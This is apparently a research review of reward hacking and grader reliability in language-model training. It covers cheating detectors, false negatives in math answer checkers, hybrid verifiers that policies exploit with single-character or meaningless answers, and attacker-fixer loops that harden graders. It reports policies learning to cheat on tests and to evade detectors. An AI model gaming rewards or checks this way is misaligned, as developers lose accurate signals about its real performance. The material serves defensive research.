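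Wong and colleagues studied imperfect detectors more closely, in the same two kinds of environment and a third, running every experiment ten times. One detector was a language model that judged each response, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. In the coding environment, simple penalties based on either detector failed in most runs. Honest performance ended slightly above the untrained model's with the judge and slightly below it with the probe. Both results were far short of training without the exploit. The policies also learned to avoid detection, so a detector's accuracy measured before training poorly predicted how well it would work.

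These failures don't show how much harm the false alarms did, because a policy that cheats also gets less practice at honest solving. A calculation by Wong and colleagues helps separate these two effects. They simulated a detector that was right 90 percent of the time and made errors at random. For a policy that solved 35 percent of problems, they estimated an average reward of 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

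The environment's reward values explain these figures. A solution earned 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and a penalty of 3.0 for a flagged rollout reproduces both estimates. Write d for the share of cheating rollouts that the detector flags, f for the share of honest ones that it flags, and s for the share of honest attempts that the grader accepts. If cheating always passes the tests and every honest attempt compiles, the average rewards are:

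- for cheating, 3.5 − 3d
- for an honest attempt, 0.5 + 3s − 3f

Honest work therefore pays better only if

d − f > 1 − s

The left-hand side is Youden's J for the detector, which must exceed 0.65 at a solve rate of 35 percent. A detector that is right 90 percent of the time meets this threshold with a J of 0.8, but one that is right 70 percent of the time has a J of only 0.4. At a solve rate of 20 percent, even the better detector only gives honest work and cheating the same expected reward.

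One more false alarm per hundred honest rollouts weakens the incentive to work honestly exactly as much as one more missed case per hundred cheating rollouts. False negatives from the grader also weaken it, because they lower s. If a grader rejects half of the correct solutions from a policy that could solve 35 percent, s falls to 17.5 percent, and the 90 percent detector is no longer good enough. If an engineer tightens the tests and adds a cheating detector at the same time, each may therefore make the other's mistakes more harmful.

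Wong and colleagues recommend accepting more false alarms because more sensitive detectors suppressed cheating better across their experiments. At its usual threshold, their probe for the coding environment caught 51 percent of cheating responses and flagged 9.6 percent of honest ones. At a lower threshold, it caught 88 percent and flagged 39.7 percent, which raised its J (the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate) from 0.41 to 0.48.

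The effect of a false flag also depends on whether training penalises the rollout or removes it. In the medical chat, Wong and colleagues used a probe that flagged 48 percent of honest responses, and cheating still fell to the level seen in training without the exploit. Performance was only 1.2 points lower than without any detector. They had switched to easier questions and removed flagged rollouts from the update instead of penalising them. Removing a correct rollout wastes it but doesn't teach the policy to avoid that solution.

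The most direct evidence on how false alarms affect training comes from runs in which the model had no opportunity to cheat, so any penalty fell on honest work. In Wu and Tang's runs of this kind, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2 percent of test problems without penalties, 15.0 percent with penalties from a language-model judge, and 12.7 percent with penalties based on the model's internal activations. Wu and Tang attribute differences of this size to sampling variation. The judge may also have raised very few false alarms, so its result doesn't show that frequent ones would be harmless.

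Penalties can work well with better information. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a flat penalty on detected cheating held cheating below 20 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while true performance recovered and kept rising. But the study's interventions needed some access to the true reward or some knowledge of whether a rollout had cheated, which engineers rarely have outside an experiment.

### Tightening the grader partway through

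In almost all of these experiments, the error rule or detector is active from the first training step. In practice, engineers usually patch a grader after the policy has learned from the old version, and by then the policy may have settled into a narrow set of behaviors.

A rule that rejects one notation can be harder for a policy to learn if engineers introduce it late in training. Suppose that at the start of training a policy solves 20 percent of problems and writes half of its correct answers in a notation that the rule allows. A group of four rollouts then has a 34 percent chance of containing at least one accepted answer. If engineers introduce the rule only after several hundred steps, when the policy solves 90 percent of problems but uses the allowed notation just 1 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 4 percent. The policy might still learn to satisfy the rule, as both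 models did with the rule against English, but those models had not first spent hundreds of steps earning rewards for English answers.

In one set of experiments, Egashira and colleagues alternated within a run between a grader with false positives and a faultless one. Using the faultless grader on every tenth step was enough to keep performance from plateauing, though improvement was still delayed. In most cases, the policy kept producing whatever triggered the false positives and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. This suggests that a policy can keep old habits under a stricter grader as long as they don't conflict with the task. Because the stricter grader made no mistakes, the experiments provide no evidence about grader regressions.

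The tasks were also much simpler than many that engineers write patches for. A decimal sum has one short answer that a policy can present in many ways, and each injected rule applied equally to every problem. A patch for a software task may reject a particular design on some problems and break the environment on others, and its errors may interact with the grader's existing ones. Gupta and Joshi found no training study of faulty grading in agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

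## Audits of answer checkers: strict formats and equivalence rules

In most of the training experiments, researchers chose which correct answers the grader would reject. Audits of math answer checkers already in use show which correct answers ordinary rules reject by accident.

A mathematical answer checker receives the policy's response and a stored reference answer. It extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it (rewrites it in a standard form), and compares it with the reference. An error at any of these three steps can cause the checker to reject a correct answer.

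Checkers usually extract the answer with a regular expression, a pattern that picks out a piece of text. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *xVerify* that such patterns often fail on long responses, which contain intermediate results and sometimes an early answer that the model later revises. For example, a checker that reads the last number in a response would extract 3 from one ending "so the floor needs 12 tiles, as in step 3" and reject a correct answer.

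Normalisation removes differences in notation that don't change the meaning. Chen and colleagues list four kinds for mathematical expressions: repairing small syntax errors, unifying the syntax, simplifying the algebra and making physical units consistent. A checker that doesn't convert units rejects "200 cm" when the reference answer is "2 m".

The checker can then compare the two answers in several ways:

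| Comparison | Rule for accepting | Correct answer it can reject |
|---|---|---|
| String | The characters match | "0.5" where the reference is "1/2" |
| Number | The values differ by less than a set tolerance | "1 + x" where the reference is "x + 1", since neither has a numerical value |
| Symbol | An algebra program finds the expressions equal | Any expression that the program cannot parse |

### Rewrites that certify a false negative

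An auditor who finds a rejected answer normally needs a person or a stronger model to decide whether it was correct. Xin avoided this in the September 2026 audit by changing only the form of the reference answer. If the reference is 1/2, then 1/2 followed by a full stop is also correct, so a checker that rejects it has produced a false negative. Adding 1 to the reference instead gives a wrong answer, so a checker that accepts it has produced a false positive.

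Xin applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four configurations of common checkers. Two used Hugging Face's Math-Verify library. One of these reads LaTeX, the notation in which models usually write mathematics, and the other reads only plain expressions. The third was a string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project, and the fourth was a cascade that tries an exact string match, then a numerical comparison, then a symbolic one.

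| Configuration | Meaning-preserving rewrites accepted | Share of failures due to whitespace and punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 50.3% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 17.5% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% | 93.0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 74.1% |

The wide range comes mostly from how each configuration handles trivial differences in text. The string normaliser deletes most stray characters before comparing, but both Math-Verify settings could reject a fraction because a full stop or line break followed it. The plain-expression setting also failed on nearly half of the rewrites that changed the markers around a formula. The two settings disagreed on 49.9 percent of the rewrites, so changing one option in this library can change the verdict on about half of such answers.

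Hugging Face had earlier reported that one checker accepted about 94 percent of its own reference answers, and attributed the rejections to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Xin's breakdown suggests a simpler repair, which is to handle whitespace and punctuation correctly. This would raise the acceptance rate of Math-Verify's default setting from 79.9 to about 98.6 percent, and that of the plain-expression setting to about 88 percent.

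The cascade failed for a different reason. It crashed or gave no verdict on 12.7 percent of the rewrites, but accepted all the others. If a training run assigns a reward of 0 when a checker crashes, the crash has the same effect on the policy as a rejection. Engineers who record crashes separately can send those answers to another checker instead of loosening the comparison.

These acceptance rates don't estimate how many correct answers a checker rejects in training, because policies don't produce every rewrite equally often. Xin also scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, so the rates cover somewhat different groups of rewrites. The ranking also depends on the reference answers, about 2,000 of which were synthetic and added because sets and intervals are rare in existing datasets. Without the synthetic answers, the string normaliser accepted 87.8 percent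 and fell just behind the cascade at 88.3 percent, while the plain-expression setting stayed far behind at 57.5 percent.

### What a tolerance lets through

The cascade accepts numerical answers within one part in 10,000 of the reference. This tolerance lets a policy write 3.1416 for π, but the permitted error grows with the size of the answer, so 10,001 passes for 10,000. When Xin created wrong answers by adding 1 to whole-number references, the cascade rejected every one below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards. The other three configurations rejected them all.

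About one in six of the whole-number references was large enough to be affected. Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, and a policy trained with this checker would not be corrected for them when the answer is large. If the reference were 1,000,000, the checker would accept even 1,000,050. The false-positive rate averages 16 percent, but the error is predictable because it depends entirely on the size of the answer.

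An engineer could close the gap by comparing answers exactly whenever the reference is a whole number, but this would reject some correct answers when the reference has been rounded. For example, if the exact volume of a cylinder is 5,000π and the reference is stored as 15,708, an answer of 15,707.96 would pass under the tolerance but fail under exact comparison. To avoid this, the engineer needs to know which references are rounded, and the stored numbers alone don't show that.

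### How often checkers reject real responses

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on model-written responses. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets and had GPT-4o decide which responses matched the reference answer. Two people also labelled 1,000 examples, including some from general science, and agreed closely with GPT-4o.

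On mathematics, all three checkers had a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that at least 99 percent of the answers they accepted were correct. Their average recall, the share of correct answers accepted, ranged from 0.86 to 0.93. One minus recall is the false-negative rate, shown here for responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open model at the time:

| Dataset | Verl | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
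|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| DeepScaleR | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| ORZ-Math | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 65% | 42% | 53% |

Verl's checker mainly matches strings, while the other two parse LaTeX, which explains much of the difference in mathematics. But parsing doesn't help when a checker needs the question to interpret the answer. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the reference was π/4 and the model answered 45°. In another, the reference used the compact notation for choosing 4 items from n, and the model wrote the same quantity as a fraction. Answers in general science vary more in form, and the checkers rejected 42 to 65 percent of correct responses in that category.

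Math-Verify also accepted a smaller share of correct responses from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. If so, the false-negative rate could rise as a policy improves. But they compared different models, and a single policy in training might instead learn the notation its checker accepts.

Xu and colleagues examined the rejected responses from four attempts at each problem in a large mathematical dataset and found that 38.5 percent of the rejections were mistakes. They counted a response as a false negative only if two language models both judged it correct, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one error. Of the 95,000 problems with at least one rejection, 42.1 percent had a correct response among the rejected ones. Every response in the sample contained a boxed answer, so these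 figures exclude correct answers that a checker rejected because they were not boxed.

Xu and colleagues found that the most common cause of these rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. Xin's audit found problems with whitespace and punctuation instead because it tested a fixed list of rewrites, while Xu and colleagues counted what a model wrote. An engineer deciding what to repair first would want counts from the policy's own outputs. Xin's rewrites are more useful for finding the exact rule at fault, and could also be used as a quick test of a new grader.

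Xu and colleagues also checked the rewards during training. On average, about 20 percent of all rollouts at each step were correct but rejected. Early in training, the checker rejected every rollout for 50 percent of problems, whereas language models rejected every rollout for only 35 percent. Therefore, 30 percent of the problems for which the checker rejected every rollout had at least one correct rollout. This is direct evidence that natural false negatives remove learning signal from hard problems, as the theory predicts. The size of the effect is less certain because Xu and colleagues had chosen problems with low recorded pass rates, which can result from the checker rejecting correct answers.

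### Adding a second checker

Both groups tried to recover wrongly rejected answers by sending every rejection to a small language model. The model doesn't recheck answers the rules accept, so it can only turn rejections into acceptances. Huang and colleagues call this combination a hybrid verifier. Xu and colleagues trained their model, TinyV, on 159,000 examples, half of them answers that the rules had wrongly rejected.

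The policy in each of these experiments was Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training data | Second checker | Tests | Rules alone | With second checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Six in mathematics | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| Skywork-OR1 | general-verifier | Six in mathematics | 58.7 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | general-verifier | GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| Big-Math | TinyV | Four in mathematics | 51.82 | 54.46 |

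The gains were consistent but modest, and they were largest in science, where the rules reject the most correct answers. In the DeepScaleR run, more training did not close the gap. Huang and colleagues conclude that extra computation can't substitute for a better checker. That conclusion fits the theoretical result that some losses persist when errors are systematic.

Some of the differences between these gains are about as large as the measurement uncertainty. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the same paper, reported an improvement of more than 3 points on DeepScaleR. The revised version averages one of the six tests over 32 samples per problem instead of using a single sample. The hybrid run's score on that test fell from 70.0 to 64.1, and the overall gain shrank to 2.3 points.

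The rules used to score the final tests also reject correct answers. In the first version of their paper, Huang and colleagues regraded the trained models with GPT-4o. The untrained model's score on the Minerva Math test rose from 25.7 to 39.0, although its answers had not changed. Under GPT-4o's grading, the hybrid run scored 2.0 points higher than the rules-only run.

Nearly all of TinyV's gain came from one test, HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are difficult for rules to check. Xu and colleagues built the set and scored it with a language model. TinyV raised the result there from 58.64 to 68.68 percent, while the average on the other three tests rose only from 49.5 to 49.7. With a second policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that average rose by 1.6 points. The training problems were also ones on which the rules had already produced false negatives. The experiment therefore shows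 that repairing rejections helps with the kinds of problems the rules mishandle, but it is weaker evidence about mathematics in general.

Xu and colleagues also trained the same policy on DeepScaleR, an easier dataset whose answers are mostly plain numbers and simple expressions. The policy scored 53.01 percent on HardVerify-Math, compared with 58.64 percent after training on hard-to-check problems with the unrepaired rules. The datasets differ in other ways, but the result is a reason not to delete every problem that a strict checker handles badly.

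### Why better accuracy can bring little reward

Chen and colleagues trained xVerify, a family of checkers, on responses from 15 language models. They expanded the data with more than 1,000 ways of phrasing a final answer, such as putting it in a box or changing the sentence around it. Every xVerify model exceeded 95 percent accuracy on fixed test sets. But Gupta and Joshi report that when xVerify replaced Math-Verify as the reward in training, the policy improved by only 0.8 points.

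The gain was probably small because the policies in this study learned to box their answers for Math-Verify. During training, a policy can stop using formats that the checker handles poorly, so a better checker has fewer mistakes left to correct than it would on a fixed test set, where those formats remain.

The benefit may be larger when the form of the answer is harder to change. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) examined answers that are complicated mathematical expressions. In training runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, a strong model-based checker mattered more when the data was harder to verify. The paper also compared checkers on 168 difficult cases, which the researchers had selected because Math-Verify disagreed with o3, an OpenAI model. Math-Verify matched the correct label in only 5.95 percent of these cases, while o3 was right in about 158. Because the researchers selected for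 disagreement, these results don't show how often Math-Verify is wrong in general.

### When the more lenient checker becomes the exploit

A second checker can also accept incorrect answers, and a policy may learn to produce them. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to recognise correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected. On a fixed set of such rejections, fine-tuning raised the model's recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

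During training on DeepScaleR, the fine-tuned checker's rewards matched GPT-4o's verdicts for about 450 steps. Then the rewards rose sharply while the share of answers GPT-4o marked correct fell. The policy had begun to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long meaningless text, and the checker accepted both. The best model from that run scored 55.6, barely above the 55.0 from rules alone, and accuracy later collapsed. On general science, the policy ended at 35.9, slightly below its score before training.

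The model Huang and colleagues started from caused no such collapse, even though it accepted 23.6 percent of answers made only of meaningless symbols in a separate test. They suggest that the policy was too weak to find this flaw. A training run without a collapse therefore doesn't show that a checker is safe to use with a stronger policy.

The revised paper adds a more encouraging result with a 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify. This model gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, so misleading text in the answer has less reasoning to influence. It accepted at most 1.1 percent of the deceptive answers in each of six main categories. When it served as the second checker in training, the gap between its rewards and GPT-4o's verdicts never exceeded 0.004. This suggests that engineers can recover some rejected answers without creating an easy exploit, but this conclusion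 rests on one training run with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

### Rewarding the format itself

Besides requiring a readable answer, some training runs reward or penalise its format separately. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions reliably. They report that a rigid format reward, such as one for putting answers in boxes, discouraged exploration and lowered the performance the models could reach, especially for models that struggled to follow instructions at the start. They therefore gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, with no separate reward for format.

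*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) shows that a strict format can be harmless. Its checker read only the text between a pair of answer tags and required an exact match with the reference, with no separate reward for formatting. The prompt led even the untrained model to use the tags most of the time, and it quickly learned to use them more reliably.

The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on how often the policy already meets the requirement. Suppose a policy solves 20 percent of problems, and its format doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If it uses the required format 90 percent of the time, a group of eight rollouts has an 80 percent chance of containing an accepted answer. If it uses the format only 10 percent of the time, the chance is 15 percent. Most groups then contain no accepted answer, so the policy can't learn either the mathematics or the format from them.

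The required answer format also has to suit the rest of the checker. In Xin's audit, the default setting of Math-Verify accepted 75.1 percent of boxed answers, while the string normaliser accepted none, because it is designed to run after another program has removed the box. If an engineer required boxes to stop policies from listing many possible answers, then passed the boxed text directly to that normaliser, the checker would reject every correct answer.

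### From a strict checker to a patched one

None of these audits compared a grader before and after an exploit patch, but the differences between checkers give a rough idea of how many correct answers a stricter rule can reject. On DeepScaleR, replacing Math-Verify with Verl's string matching would have raised the false-negative rate from 6 to 14 percent. At least 8 percent of correct answers would have gone from accepted to rejected, and more if Verl also accepted some that Math-Verify rejected.

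Huang and colleagues' results allow a closer estimate of how many correct answers one realistic patch would reject. An engineer who discovered the meaningless answers that exploited the hybrid checker could remove its second checker and use Math-Verify alone. Because the hybrid accepted everything that Math-Verify accepted, the fall in recall equals the share of correct answers newly rejected, which is 3.8 percent on DeepScaleR (from 97.3 to 93.5 percent accepted) and 5.6 percent on Skywork-OR1. The patch would still be worthwhile, since on Skywork-OR1 a model trained with rules alone scored 58.7, compared with 55.5 for one trained with the exploited hybrid. Replacing the second checker with the more robust xVerify could avoid most of these rejections.

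These estimates come from responses by a fixed model never trained with the hybrid. A policy trained for hundreds of steps with the more lenient grader would not have been pushed to keep to notation that Math-Verify can read, so strict rules, if restored, might reject a larger share of its correct answers.

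## Hardening trials: what blocking exploits costs legitimate solutions

In a hardening trial, researchers patch a grader against exploits that worked, then record how often it still accepts honest attempts. This measures a patch's effect on legitimate solutions more directly than comparing two answer checkers, which gives only an estimate. Two trials from 2026 report these rates in detail. Zhong and colleagues published the first in June, and Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) presented a revised method in October in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. All six researchers who wrote the June paper also worked on the October one, so the later trial is an improved version of the earlier one, not an independent replication.

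### How the loop works

Both trials give language models three roles. An attacker tries to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer reads a record of the attack and edits the grader to block it. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the patch is kept only if the solver passes. The cycle repeats until the attacker finds no working exploit or reaches the limit on rounds of attack, which was 10 in the June trial and 15 in the October one.

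The loop needs a solver because a fixer could otherwise block every exploit by rejecting everything. One half of the June trial left out the solver model to save time, and accidentally showed why it is needed.

In that trial, Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, played both attacker and fixer. The attacker could read the grader's code, and fixers working on different tasks shared defences through a code repository. Zhong and colleagues then had stronger models test the hardened graders without seeing the code. These models attacked without hints, attacked with descriptions of publicly known exploits, and tried to solve the tasks honestly.

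### A reference solution as the only check

All 100 KernelBench tasks in the June trial use the same kind of grader, so Zhong and colleagues measured the results on one task, multiplying square matrices. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 49 honest solutions and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 50. Every version of the grader scored these same solutions. An honest solution counted as accepted if its reported speed was at least half that of the reference, and an attack counted as successful if its reported speedup was at least twelvefold.

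| Grader version | Honest solutions accepted (Gemini / Opus) | Unhinted attacks that succeeded (Gemini / Opus) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% / 90% | 76% / 61% |
| Iteration 5, as patched | 0% / 0% | 0% / 2% |
| Iteration 5, relaxed afterwards | 98% / 92% | 61% / 2% |
| Iteration 8, as patched | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Iteration 11, as patched | 94% / 22% | 0% / 0% |
| Iteration 13 (final), as patched | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
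| Iterations 8, 11 and 13, relaxed afterwards | 98% / 92% | 0% / 0% |

In this case, defences broke `load_inline`, the call for custom GPU code, while the reference solution kept passing. The grader accepted 48 of Gemini's 49 programs before hardening and none of the same 49 at iteration 8. Because the programs were identical, a change in the model's behaviour can't explain the drop.

At iterations 8 and 13 the patched grader rejected honest solutions as well as every attack, including the hinted ones. It looked perfect when judged by attack success alone, but a policy trained on it with solutions of these kinds would have received no reward to learn from.

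The recovery at iteration 11 came from a fixer that did more than the loop required. No attacker ran in that round, and the fixer only had to import defences from the shared repository. It then also wrote a small test solution that used `load_inline`, saw it fail, and narrowed the defence responsible. Over the next two rounds, the loop overwrote this repair by importing the broad version again from tasks whose fixers had not run this test.

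Sharing defences therefore spread a mistake as well as useful patches. All the defences in the final grader for this task came from fixers working on other tasks. In a comparison run without sharing, the grader accepted 98 percent of Gemini's honest solutions and 90 percent of Opus's, and hinted attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time for Gemini and never for Opus. The grader for this task could therefore get nearly all of the protection without the faulty defences, though this is a single run.

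### Relaxing the defences

After the loop finished, Zhong and colleagues gave the fixer the grader's code and one honest solution that it rejected, and asked for the smallest edit that would let the solution pass. The fixer had no list of known exploits. It found and relaxed two faulty defences in a single call.

One of them had disabled the inspection tools that `load_inline` relies on. The other ran each timed trial in a new thread. This broke programs that opened their own connection to NVIDIA's matrix library, because the connection stopped working when the next trial began. Opus usually wrote such programs, while Gemini usually used PyTorch's shared connection. The fixer at iteration 11 had repaired only the first fault, so the grader accepted 94 percent of Gemini's solutions and 22 percent of Opus's.

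The same patch can have very different false-negative rates for two competent models. An engineer who tested the iteration-11 grader only with Gemini's solutions would have seen a four-point drop and might have accepted the patch. During training, a policy that wrote solutions like Opus's would lose most of its reward at first, though it might learn to use the shared connection instead.

Relaxing both defences restored acceptance of honest solutions to between 92 and 98 percent, and attack success stayed at zero from iteration 8 onwards. At iteration 5, however, relaxing them raised the success rate of Gemini's attacks from 0 to 61 percent without hints and from 5 to 41 percent with hints. Many of these attacks had probably failed before only because the grader broke their code, as it did with honest solutions. By iteration 8, the loop had added other defences that stopped the attacks and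 didn't depend on breaking their code. An engineer who relaxes an over-strict rule therefore has to rerun the old attacks as well as the honest solutions.

### Solution narrowing on Terminal Bench

The other half of the June trial used a solver model, so it shows how much of the problem remains when the loop works as designed. Zhong and colleagues hardened 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark in which agents work at a command line. Unhinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 39.2 percent of the time before hardening and 16.7 percent afterwards. Hardening also lowered the legitimate solve rate from 76.1 to 65.2 percent, as mentioned earlier.

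Zhong and colleagues call this effect "solution narrowing". Every accepted patch lets at least one solution through, but the range of accepted solutions shrinks. Their example is the logistic-regression task, where the added tests rejected regularised solutions.

A single honest attempt is a weak test of whether a patch rejects correct solutions. A patch that rejects 30 percent of them still passes the test 70 percent of the time. Small losses can also build up over many patches. If each of ten patches rejects 2 percent of the correct solutions that the previous version accepted, each has a 98 percent chance of passing its own test, but together they reject about 18 percent.

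The size of the fall is uncertain. If hardening had no effect, a difference this large in the number of passing attempts would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time (p = 0.011). This calculation treats the three attempts at each task as independent, although a bad patch is likely to affect all three. At least one attempt passed on 65 of the 77 tasks before hardening and on 57 afterwards, which is weaker evidence of a fall (p = 0.112). However, this measure is coarser, because it counts a task with one passing attempt the same as a task with three.

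Zhong and colleagues also hardened the tasks using versions of the method with parts removed. Pooling the attempts scored by the original graders in all three runs gives a steadier baseline of 79.2 percent.

| Hardening method | Legitimate solve rate | Unhinted attack success | Hinted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pooled) | 79.2% | 42.3% | 51.6% |
| Attacker reads the grader, fixers share defences | 64.8% | 16.9% | 39.5% |
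| Attacker reads the grader, no sharing | 72.6% | 24.0% | 45.9% |
| Attacker cannot read the grader, fixers share defences | 77.0% | 22.3% | 56.2% |

The method that blocked the most attacks also lost the most legitimate solutions, with a reduction of 14.5 points against the pooled baseline. When the attacker could not read the grader, hardening still nearly halved unhinted attack success, and the 2.2-point loss of legitimate solutions could be due to chance. But this version did not protect against the known exploits described in the hints. An engineer worried only about exploits a policy might discover on its own during training could reasonably prefer it to the full method.

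### Three checks on every patch

The October trial changed the procedure in two ways. Before the loop begins, an automatic step moves the grader into a separate container, an isolated copy of the environment, and transfers only the files on a list of expected outputs. This step alone cut the success rate of unhinted attacks on Terminal Bench from 69.9 to 30.1 percent and of hinted attacks from 95.4 to 18.3 percent. The rate of legitimate solves did not fall, going from 93.1 to 94.4 percent. Isolation blocks attacks on the grader's tools without checking how a solution was written.

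Zeng and colleagues then required every patch to pass three checks:

- In the patch review, a model compares the grader before and after the change. It blocks meaningless tests, weakened tests, and numerical tolerances narrower than the benchmark's own.
- In the replay, the patched grader scores a stored collection of legitimate solutions.
- In the fresh solve, a model attempts the task from the original instruction alone, without the reference solution or the grader's code.

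If a patch fails a check, the fixer receives the reasons and can try again. Fresh solutions that pass and can be replayed join the stored collection, so later patches are tested against more solutions. On one task, the collection grew from 13 to 16 solutions over four patches.

The replay and the fresh solve both run code, which matters because a model can misjudge a patch. In Rajan's audit of software tasks, execution confirmed only one of seven repairs that a model judge had approved.

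The task pytorch-model-cli, which asks for a command-line image classifier, shows why testing a patched grader only on stored solutions is not enough. The fixer added tests to catch solutions that guessed the answer from an image's file name, and it shortened the list of files passed to the grader. All 11 stored solutions passed. A fresh solver then wrote a correct program whose launcher depended on `cli_tool.py`, and it failed because that file was no longer on the list. The loop rejected the patch. On the next try, the fixer restored the file to the list and kept the new tests, and all 11 stored solutions and another fresh one passed.

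### Removing the checks

Zeng and colleagues repeated the hardening with parts of the method removed to find out what each part contributed. They used 102 tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, could both solve and exploit. Luna ran the loop, and Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 5 tested the results with three attempts per task in each condition. An attack counted as successful only if it earned the reward and a judge model confirmed it was an exploit.

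| Method | Legitimate solve rate | Unhinted attacks | Hinted attacks | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate container only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Full loop with all checks | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Without replay | 87.6% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 65.7% |
| Without fresh solve | 91.5% | 9.8% | 5.2% | 73.2% |
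| Without patch review | 93.5% | 13.7% | 7.8% | 66.3% |
| Without any checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |
| Loop's attacker cannot read the grader | 93.8% | 25.8% | 15.7% | 91.2% |
| Fixed list of output files | 93.8% | 24.2% | 14.1% | 86.6% |
| Without separate container | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |

Dropping all three checks lowered the legitimate solve rate by 20 percentage points, or 61 of 306 attempts. It prevented only 17 more of the 306 attacks in which Opus could read the grader. Even this gain may be misleading, because a grader that rejects everything on a task also stops every attack on it. The stricter patches may have been no better at distinguishing exploits from honest work on the tasks that still functioned.

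Removing one check at a time did much less harm, which suggests that the checks overlap and any two catch most faults. Replay seems to contribute most. Without it, the final solve rate was 3.6 points lower. That difference alone could be due to chance, but the rate was also about four points lower at iterations 2, 5 and 10.

Removing the fresh solve made no measurable difference to legitimate solves, despite its success on pytorch-model-cli. It may catch real but rare faults, or the stored solutions may already cover most of the routes Opus takes. Without patch review, legitimate attempts and all three kinds of attack succeeded slightly more often. This could be because the reviewer mostly stopped fixers from weakening tests, but the differences are small and each version of the method had only one hardening run.

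In the unchecked run, the legitimate solve rate fell from 94.4 to 74.8 percent by iteration 2 and stayed between 70 and 72 percent from iteration 5 onwards. With all checks, it fell gradually from 92.8 percent at iteration 2 to 91.2 percent at iteration 15, while the success rate of attacks that used the grader's code fell from 76.8 to 63.1 percent. The later iterations therefore added considerable protection with little further loss of legitimate solves.

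### Lost tasks and lost routes

An average solve rate can fall because a grader rejects some correct solutions on many tasks or every correct solution on a few tasks. The second case is worse for training because those tasks then give no learning signal.

Counting the October trial's results by task and by attempt helps separate these cases. After hardening without checks, at least one of Opus's three attempts passed on 73.5 percent of tasks, barely more than the 71.2 percent of individual attempts that passed. So the grader accepted nothing on 27 of the 102 tasks, and it accepted 218 of 225 attempts on the other 75. Only one task had no accepted attempt before the loop began, so at least nine tenths of the lost acceptances came from tasks where the grader now rejected every attempt.

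This resembles the case in the theory where errors depend on the problem and larger groups don't help. A different policy might still find a route that Opus did not try, but an engineer training with these graders would have to expect roughly a quarter of the tasks to give no signal. With all three checks in place, only two of the 102 tasks had no accepted attempt.

### Single repairs

An engineer could also collect a batch of exploits first and patch the grader once. Zeng and colleagues tested this simpler alternative, with and without the checks, and found that the repeated loop gave stronger protection. The single repair's recorded model costs were about 25 dollars for 105 tasks, compared with 153 dollars for the full loop, so part of the loop's advantage may come from using more computation.

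A fixer that makes a single repair has only one chance to over-restrict the grader, but it must block many exploits at once and never sees how an attacker responds to the new rules. The loop can accumulate small losses of correct solutions, though it can use the stored solutions to test every new version for earlier faults.

### Results on other tasks

The Terminal Bench results might depend on the tasks being carefully written, so Zeng and colleagues also applied the full method to 155 tasks from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated terminal tasks. The first three numeric columns give the legitimate solve rate.

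| Model tested | Original grader | Separate container | After hardening | Unhinted attack success, separate container → hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.2% | 91.2% | 90.3% | 46.9% → 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.3% | 96.3% | 90.3% | 62.8% → 35.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 63.2% → 27.5% |

Even with all three checks, the loop lowered Opus's score by 6 points and Gemini's by 8, though most tasks stayed solvable. For Gemini, the number of accepted attempts fell by 37, while the number of tasks with at least one accepted attempt fell from 150 to 143. Those seven tasks can account for at most about 21 of the lost acceptances, so much of the drop came from tasks where another attempt still passed.

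Sol lost less than one point after the container step. The solver inside the loop was Luna, which is also an OpenAI model, and its fresh solutions may have protected the approaches Sol tends to use better than those the other two models tend to use. This is a guess, and the three models differ less when the comparison starts from the original grader. It would be easy to test by having several unrelated models supply the fresh solutions.

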